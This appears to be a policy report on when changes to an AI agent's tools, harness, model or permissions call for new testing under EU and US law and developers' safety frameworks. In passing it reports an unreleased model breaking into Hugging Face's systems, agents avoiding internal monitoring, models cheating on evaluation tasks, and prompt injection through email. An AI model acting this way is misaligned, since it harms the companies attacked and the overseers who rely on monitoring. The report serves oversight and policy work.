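Operators can also run quick checks after every change and save slower ones for larger changes. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that inspect the agent's actions instead of its prose. For example, a program checks that the agent calls the right tool with the right city when asked in English, Chinese or German for events in Munich. Such a test is fast and needs no judge model, but it wouldn't detect a dangerous written answer.

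Another method that takes little compute tests whether a fix prevents a known failure. Running the agent again rarely reproduces the failure, because the model's output varies and outside data may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) therefore replays most recorded responses and runs new code only at chosen points. On six recorded failures, its tests flagged every version without the fix and accepted the fixed ones. The tests don't estimate how often a new kind of failure will occur.

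Evaluators could also rerun only the tests most relevant to a change. *CASPER* (2026) selects among "slices", groups of related test cases on which the model should perform about equally well. A slice can reveal a local problem that the overall average would hide. But choosing slices only by a component's purpose would be risky, since adding a flight-search tool can weaken refusals of requests unrelated to flights. A sensible minimum is to test refusals and resistance to prompt injection whenever the model's context changes.

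A small, varied set of tasks is a good way to compare models, but it would probably miss an agent that deletes a database once in 1,000 runs. Hardy and colleagues estimated that the full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. At a fixed number of tasks, spreading them across all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

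For rare accidents like this, limiting the credential and keeping protected backups will usually reduce risk more per dollar than running thousands of extra tests. Some changes will go unnoticed until the system is in use, including those a supplier makes without warning. NIST (2026) considers monitoring after deployment necessary to confirm that a system works as expected and to detect drift. An operator can start with a small group of users, keep the old configuration ready, and switch back if refusals, tool calls or errors change unexpectedly.

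## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

A change that makes old test results unreliable doesn't always create a legal duty to test again. If the travel assistant's operator replaced a test credential with a production one, the possible damage could grow a thousandfold, but the European Union's AI Act would probably impose no new duties. The Act mainly imposes them when a system is given a new purpose, when a change affects whether a high-risk system still meets the rules, or when a model receives a large amount of extra training. US state laws focus on modified models, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve specified changes to medical AI in advance.

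### Separate rules for models and systems

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. The Act's definitions, which the European Commission has put online as *Article 3*, distinguish providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The AI developer that sells a model to the travel company is the model's provider. The travel company is the assistant's provider, and an employer whose staff book trips with the assistant is a deployer.

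The strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, or acting as a safety component in a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system must show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets requirements including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. An assistant that only books travel would not normally be high-risk, but it would have to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

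The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk duties. The dates now stand as follows, with those for models and transparency taken from the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
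| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the rules for models therefore apply, but most of the rules for changed high-risk systems do not.

### Further training of a model

Under the EU AI Act, a model counts as the same model when its own provider trains it further. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on general-purpose models that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes all later development by the provider. If the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, the provider must still assess it continuously, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

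Another company that modifies the model may become a provider itself. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this depends on whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative threshold is a modification that uses one-third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modification would reach the threshold at 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead presents the one-third threshold as the test itself. A company above the threshold has provider duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

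This threshold doesn't cover most of the component changes that raise capability. Adding a plug-in or improving the harness uses no training compute, so a company could make a model much more capable without coming close to the one-third threshold.

Tools can matter when a provider argues that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission advises the provider to submit any information that bears on capability, including expected tool use and context length. But the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards exempt an otherwise dangerous model. So the filters that distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2 could not take the underlying model out of the class, though they would count as a way of reducing its risks.

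### Tools and harnesses in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers components in more detail. The Code is voluntary, and providers that sign it can use it to show how they meet their duties. Under its safety chapter, they should consider a model's tools, computing resources and amount of human oversight when they assess systemic risk. Their evaluations should also match the expected conditions of use, for example by giving the model an equivalent harness and similar tools.

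Signatories to the Code submit a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, and they have to update it if a change materially undermines that explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, and new ways of building the model into systems. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before release. Giving a model access to a command line could therefore require a new assessment even if its weights stayed the same.

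The provider is the first to judge whether a change is material, so it matters who inside the company decides. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that providers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If these are not clearly assigned, a product team could release a new tool without telling the people who assessed the model.

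The Code applies to model providers, so it wouldn't require the travel company to assess a command line it added itself. The model's provider might have to consider such uses, but only the travel company would know exactly what its command line could access.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

For high-risk systems, the law's main test is "substantial modification". A change after release meets this test if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

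*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this test to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The paper is from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

| Change to the hiring tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It also assesses employees for promotion, uses new company data and analyses videos | Probably, unless the original assessment covered these changes |
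| It ranks applicants for every job in the company | Unclear, because the category of use stays the same |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear if results shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's settings | Unclear, although no code or training data changes |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model and accuracy changes significantly | Depends on what the original assessment anticipated |

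Changes to tools, harnesses, system prompts and filters can all affect compliance, so Schnurr recommends that official guidance cover each of them. The Commission plans such guidance, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Until it appears, the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, offers a useful principle: a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that a substantial modification didn't affect. However, it can be hard to show that a change left an aspect of an AI system unaffected.

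The exception for planned changes gives providers a reason to describe many possible changes in the original assessment. A broad plan takes more work at first but can avoid later assessments. It is useful only if it sets limits that someone can check. For instance, a plan could allow the provider to replace the model only if accuracy stays within two points for every group of applicants. A plan that states only "we may replace the model" gives almost no information about the resulting risk.

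Even a well-planned change to one AI system can cause problems in others that depend on it. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others. One of these helps set the anaesthetic, and the other monitors for complications. The provider recalibrates the first system under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two were tested with the old scores, so the monitoring system may now miss more complications. Yet each of the three systems, considered separately, may not have undergone a substantial modification.

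Small updates raise a similar problem. If the harness of a high-risk system changed several times a week, as many coding harnesses do, each release might be too small for the law to treat the system as new, even if a year's releases together changed it greatly. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of the combined effect, but warns that this would add to companies' costs.

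Providers and deployers of systems released before the high-risk rules apply are also exempt unless the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same type without an assessment. The amendments don't specify whether a new harness or underlying model is a significant change of design. The exemption might also discourage useful updates, because fixing an old system could subject it to all the new duties.

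### How duties pass along the supply chain

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building it. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the rules on supply chains, lists three ways:

- It puts its own name on an existing high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

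The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It still has to help the new provider, and the 2026 amendments specify that this help can include technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under a separate rule, anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and help to give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendments also allow fines for breaches of either rule.

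Schnurr points out that the two rules may conflict. A provider that forbids high-risk uses doesn't have to help a customer that becomes the new provider. But if the customer uses the original provider's system as a component, the rule for suppliers may still require a written agreement, because that rule has no similar opt-out.

### Agents and intended purpose

An agent's purpose can be hard to establish because the same assistant may book travel and compare job applicants. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company that uses a general-purpose system to build a CV-ranking tool has clearly created a high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds the case less clear when staff ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills.

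A more autonomous system could also start a high-risk task that nobody assigned. For example, an agent asked to "sort out staffing for the summer" might rank applicants as one step of the job. Schnurr argues that the rule on changed purposes fits this case poorly because it assumes a person or company decided to change the purpose.

Under draft Commission guidelines from 2026, regulators would treat several connected AI systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influenced a decision about an individual, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This would also cover agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A company could not avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline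 for comments, so the final guidelines may differ.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

A missing safeguard can make a system illegal in the EU, whatever its stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that weren't designed for this if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without much technical modification and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include refusal training, filters and limits on use.

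A product with effective filters could therefore be lawful, while another with the same model but without effective filters could be banned. This rule fits the technical evidence better than a training threshold does, because it depends on what the whole system can produce. However, it applies to only a few kinds of output and wouldn't cover an agent that could delete a customer's database.

### California, New York and the FDA

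California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach.

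SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. A developer could choose to count changes to tools, though the law's wording refers to the model. A customer that adds a plug-in has not trained a frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish a report.

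The FDA's approach to medical devices is more precise about future changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to market a device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that would justify release.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

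If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. It couldn't allow the software to detect tumours too, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

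A plan like this would suit an AI agent with a narrow job and a stable set of tools. It would be much harder to write for a general assistant, whose users can connect plug-ins that didn't exist when the regulator approved the plan. The EU exception for planned changes is similar, but under the FDA's plan the company must commit to a method and a standard before it knows the results.

### A company adds payment tools to a bought model

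Suppose the travel company buys access to a model and gives its assistant a tool that can spend up to $50,000 per booking. The company hasn't trained the model, so it doesn't become a model provider. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the supplier keeps the duties for the model, while the company that builds the system takes on those for the system. Booking travel is not a high-risk use, so adding the tool doesn't require a conformity assessment. SB 53 wouldn't require a new report either.

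The result would be different for a high-risk system. For example, a contractor might let a public agency's software, which recommends who should receive benefits, stop payments automatically. If the original assessment did not cover this change, and the change affected human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements, the contractor would have made a substantial modification and become the provider.

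The AI Act treats the two systems differently because it focuses on uses that could harm people's health, safety or rights. The size of the possible loss doesn't explain the difference, since the travel assistant might control more money. Payment, contract and data protection laws may still apply to the travel company, but they don't necessarily require it to test how its agent behaves with the new credential.

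### A user installs a third-party skill

People who use an assistant in their private lives are not deployers under the Act. At work, the employer is usually the deployer, even if an employee chose the skill. Under recent Commission guidelines on transparency, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. Being a deployer doesn't require technical control, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026).

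If the skill helps with expense claims, the change probably creates no new duties. A free, open-source skill that ranks job applicants is a harder case. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that approves the skill for hiring may have changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. If one recruiter installs it without permission, it is less certain that the employer has become the provider.

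The employer might then get little help. The skill's author would be exempt from the written agreement because the skill is open-source, and the assistant's original provider could refuse to help if its terms clearly prohibited high-risk uses. The employer could therefore be responsible for showing that the skill, assistant and model work together safely, even though it made none of them.

A skill that steals data is a different problem because the assistant's official purpose stays the same. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, has a more suitable test. Schnurr explains that, under draft guidance on the Act, the test is whether a software update introduces new routes for attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The guidance covers product updates, so it might not apply when a user adds someone else's skill.

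### A provider silently updates the harness

A harness update leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't create a new model under the EU guidelines. If a company that has signed the Code of Practice provides both the model and the harness, it may still have to update its risk assessment before changing the harness. An update that added a command line or let the agent run for much longer would probably require this. A small change to the wording of a prompt probably wouldn't, although it can change what the model refuses to do.

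Under the substantial modification rule, the provider of a high-risk system has to decide whether an update was planned and whether it affects compliance. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary assistants. Schnurr also finds that the Act contains little on how companies in a supply chain should notify one another of changes. Unless its contract requires notice, a customer might therefore learn of an update only when its own tests start to fail.

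Many providers try a new version on a few users first and compare its results with the old version's. It isn't clear whether this legally counts as testing before release or as deployment of a modified system. The Act has a formal procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but Schnurr found no equivalent for general-purpose models or ordinary systems.

### Whether to regulate models or systems

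The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers and regulators focus too much on the model. They point out that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. An email asking customers to follow a link may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and a model often can't distinguish the two. Training it to refuse every suspicious request would block much legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour putting most defences outside the model, such as filters that detect fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

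Later experiments with agents strengthen this argument. The Llama model that Pan and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had tools, so its chat score would have been a poor basis for regulating the agent. Examining a model reveals even less about what the system has permission to do. The PocketOS accident depended on an access token with overly broad permissions, and a regulator could have examined the model thoroughly without learning that the token existed.

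People who favour rules for developers can accept all of this and still argue that regulating developers is more practical. A few companies train the most capable models, while thousands build systems with them. Developers also know the most about how their models were trained, and can make a change that protects every customer. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly one company could stop access for everybody. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. They could examine a handful of developers much more closely than thousands of deployers.

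Supporters of system rules reply that a developer can't foresee every use. Schnurr notes that a provider with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor what they build. Developers can partly address this with best-case tests, whose results also cover many weaker configurations. But these tests cover only capability, because no laboratory test can set an upper limit on the credentials a customer might later supply.

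Criminals won't follow system rules. They can download a capable model, remove its safeguards and run it in any harness, which is a strong reason to assess dangerous abilities before a developer publishes the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach partly addresses this problem, since better email filters and quicker software repairs protect people whichever model an attacker uses. Such defences would do less against a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

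The evidence supports dividing the duties according to who can control each risk. Developers are best placed to test for dangerous capabilities because they have the weights and the resources for extensive tests. Operators are better placed to control the system's authority and exposure because they choose its credentials and decide which outside sources can reach the model. Suppliers of harnesses and plug-ins need to tell operators about updates, since operators may not otherwise know that their systems have changed.

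EU law already divides duties in roughly this way for the most advanced models and for high-risk systems, but it leaves a gap for ordinary agents with powerful credentials, such as the travel assistant that can spend $50,000. A narrow rule could fill much of this gap without requiring a full conformity assessment. It could, for instance, require companies to check an agent's permissions and test its safeguards before letting it move large sums or permanently delete data.

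## What developers' policies and outside testing cover

A developer may have promised a new assessment even where the law doesn't require one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

The frameworks focus on very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The damage from an agent deleting one company's database would fall far below either threshold, so these policies offer little protection against such accidents.

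### What triggers a new assessment

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Text in quotation marks is the companies' own wording.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Separate analysis if it is "significantly more capable" than models already analysed | Covers "every frontier model" it plans to release | Full assessment before the first outside release |
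| Updated model | Same test as for a new model | Covers "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Covers "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for release |
| Better elicitation | No separate trigger | Will "reassess our evaluations as needed" | May test more often if its "safety buffer is no longer adequate" |
| New tools | No separate trigger | Covers "significant new features" that make an old report inapplicable | No separate trigger |
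| New deployment conditions | Regular reports must cover internal models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" | Reviews the remaining risk before outside release if the model has reached a danger threshold |
| Changed safeguards | Will "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Reviews safeguards that are "not working as expected" | Internal review of "material updates to a safety case" |

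OpenAI's wording fits modular systems best, because adding a tool could be enough to require an assessment. However, the tool would have to be a significant new feature, and the system could plausibly have reached a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

When Google DeepMind finishes further training on an existing model, it routinely compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. A new harness involves no training, so it wouldn't prompt this check. The company could still decide to test again, and it also monitors models after release.

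Anthropic relies mainly on a fixed schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change and judging it important, but it can delay reporting. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date might not appear for almost seven months. A coding harness could go through several hundred releases in that time, at the rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured for most of the harnesses they studied.

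An earlier version of Anthropic's policy directly addressed better elicitation. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of training) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The current policy has no such trigger, although the regular reports could cover the same improvements.

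Anthropic's rule on safeguards also applies mostly after a change is made. The company can change a safeguard without a new assessment, as long as it reports noteworthy changes and makes a strong attempt to ensure that lasting ones don't significantly increase risk. For example, this policy didn't require Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis before it narrowed Fable's biology filters in August 2026.

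All three companies decide for themselves whether a change is "significant" or "material". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports that version's stricter security but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Much the same criticism applies to the other two frameworks.

### OpenAI's practice since July 2026

OpenAI's published framework has not kept up with its practice. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI was still using the existing version to classify a model on 1 September.

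Newer practice focuses more on what a model can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, practical work by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review of both its abilities and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. A model could therefore need a new review because its access was about to expand, even if its weights hadn't changed.

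OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

These reviews don't cover the credentials that customers later give the model.

### Allowing for tools that outsiders add later

Developers can't test tools that don't exist yet, so they try to make their tests demanding enough to account for future ones. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could get from the model by using the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning harnesses. Google DeepMind also adds harnesses and extra computing power to estimate the abilities of "systems that will likely be produced with the model".

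Some of OpenAI's danger thresholds include tools. Its highest level for cybersecurity, called Critical, can apply to a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The highest level for biology can apply if someone could connect the model to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological threat. A model could therefore reach a threshold that it would miss without tools, and the evaluation result depends on which tools the evaluators provide.

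The second method is to leave a safety margin by acting before a test shows that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses and elicitation keep improving. It also sometimes treats a model as over the threshold if the company can't show otherwise.

OpenAI took precautions with its Astra model before it had firm evidence that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule them out. The company paused a significant number of research projects involving Astra until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold "with the right tools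 and access". Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks.

Google DeepMind sets its margin with "alert thresholds" slightly below each danger threshold. They are meant to give a warning in case a model reaches the danger threshold before the next full assessment. If a model crosses an alert threshold but the company judges it is still far from the danger threshold, the company may move the alert threshold. This could correct an alert threshold that was set too low, but it also means the margin isn't fixed.

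The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and those that might be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of future progress. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though Anthropic judged that this was unlikely to have hidden much ability.

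One good component could also use up a sixfold buffer without any further training, if the buffer can be compared with the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated. Some of those gains were above 20.

### The assumptions in a METR report

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 coding model from OpenAI, lists the assumptions behind its conclusion. METR concluded that, if existing trends continued, OpenAI's models were unlikely within about six months to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control.

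METR relied on several statements from OpenAI that it had not independently verified. Those most relevant to components were:

- OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It was not relying on the model for critical safety work.
- The model could not carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight.

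The first statement concerns capability and the last two concern authority. If OpenAI later built a much better internal tool or removed the human oversight, part of the argument would no longer hold, even if the model's weights stayed the same. The list therefore also shows which changes should prompt a new assessment.

METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then checked whether its setup was limiting the model's performance. The model could use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but gained little beyond 5 million. It did significantly worse with OpenAI's Codex harness than with METR's own, with an estimated time horizon of under an hour, and also seemed to do worse with a simple harness that compressed old context. METR couldn't run the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was approximate.

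Removing seven faulty tasks made a larger difference, raising the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting successful cheating as success would have raised the original estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that neither change would affect its conclusion.

To allow for later progress, METR resampled its data many times. For each sample, it estimated the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected the trend forward. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model internally for some time before release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

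This is about five times the central estimate, but only 2.3 times the top of the 95% interval. Much of the apparent margin therefore covers uncertainty about the model METR had already tested. The rest is based on past trends rather than tests with future tools. METR warns that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

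METR also thought its estimate was cautious because agents had usually done worse in messy real-world settings than on its software tasks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. However, a better harness might reduce those errors without changing the benchmark score much, so this extra margin could also shrink.

The evaluation did not cover misuse, biological weapons or alignment, meaning whether the model's goals match what its developers intended. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

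### What outside evaluators can see

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff from the evaluator METR would get access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared these staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

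Inside access can reveal problems that tests of a finished model would miss. Before the November agreements, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI later began monitoring those runs for its most capable models. But readers may see only part of the evidence. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

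An evaluator working inside a company could examine a filter or harness that changes months after release. But METR's two autumn reports covered the companies' internal use of AI, not later changes to their products.

Anthropic's policy also requires its Risk Reports to discuss noteworthy changes to safeguards since the previous report, so an outside reviewer of the full report would learn about them. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But an outside review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if the report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this research threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so compulsory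 reviews may soon become more common.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is less definite. It provides for outside tests of a model's abilities if the company decides a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

### Voluntary testing by the US government

Little is public about how the US government tests models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October argued that the system worked like licensing in practice, partly because of the export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

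The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government tests models with strong harnesses, or whether it expects developers to return for another test when they add a major tool that the pre-release test didn't cover.

Outside audits may fill part of this gap. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

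### What makers of agent products disclose

Companies that sell finished agents usually publish less about safety than the developers of the underlying models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their makers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which is a report on tests and safeguards.

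A company whose documents are missing may still have run tests, but customers can't check what it tested. Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety results. Those results may not apply to the agent, because its maker may have added a browser, a memory and different permissions, but a customer could easily assume that they do.

### Who tests a system assembled from several firms' parts

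Suppose the travel company buys a model from one developer, runs it in another firm's harness, connects an airline's plug-in and supplies its own mailbox credential. The model's developer has probably tested it for catastrophic abilities using stronger tools than these, so those results should still hold for the assistant.

The harness maker may have tested its product with a different model, and the airline may have checked only that its plug-in books the right seat. None of them would normally test whether a stranger's email could make this combination send out private messages. Embedded evaluators and government testers work with the model developers, so they wouldn't normally see this combination either.

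Unless the system is high-risk under EU law, the travel company or a tester it hires therefore usually has to do the job. The company is the only party that knows the whole configuration, but it may have the least expertise. Testing is easier if the company asks each supplier for a record of the configuration the supplier tested and for advance notice of updates. If a supplier won't give notice, the company can rerun its own standard set of tests on a fixed schedule.
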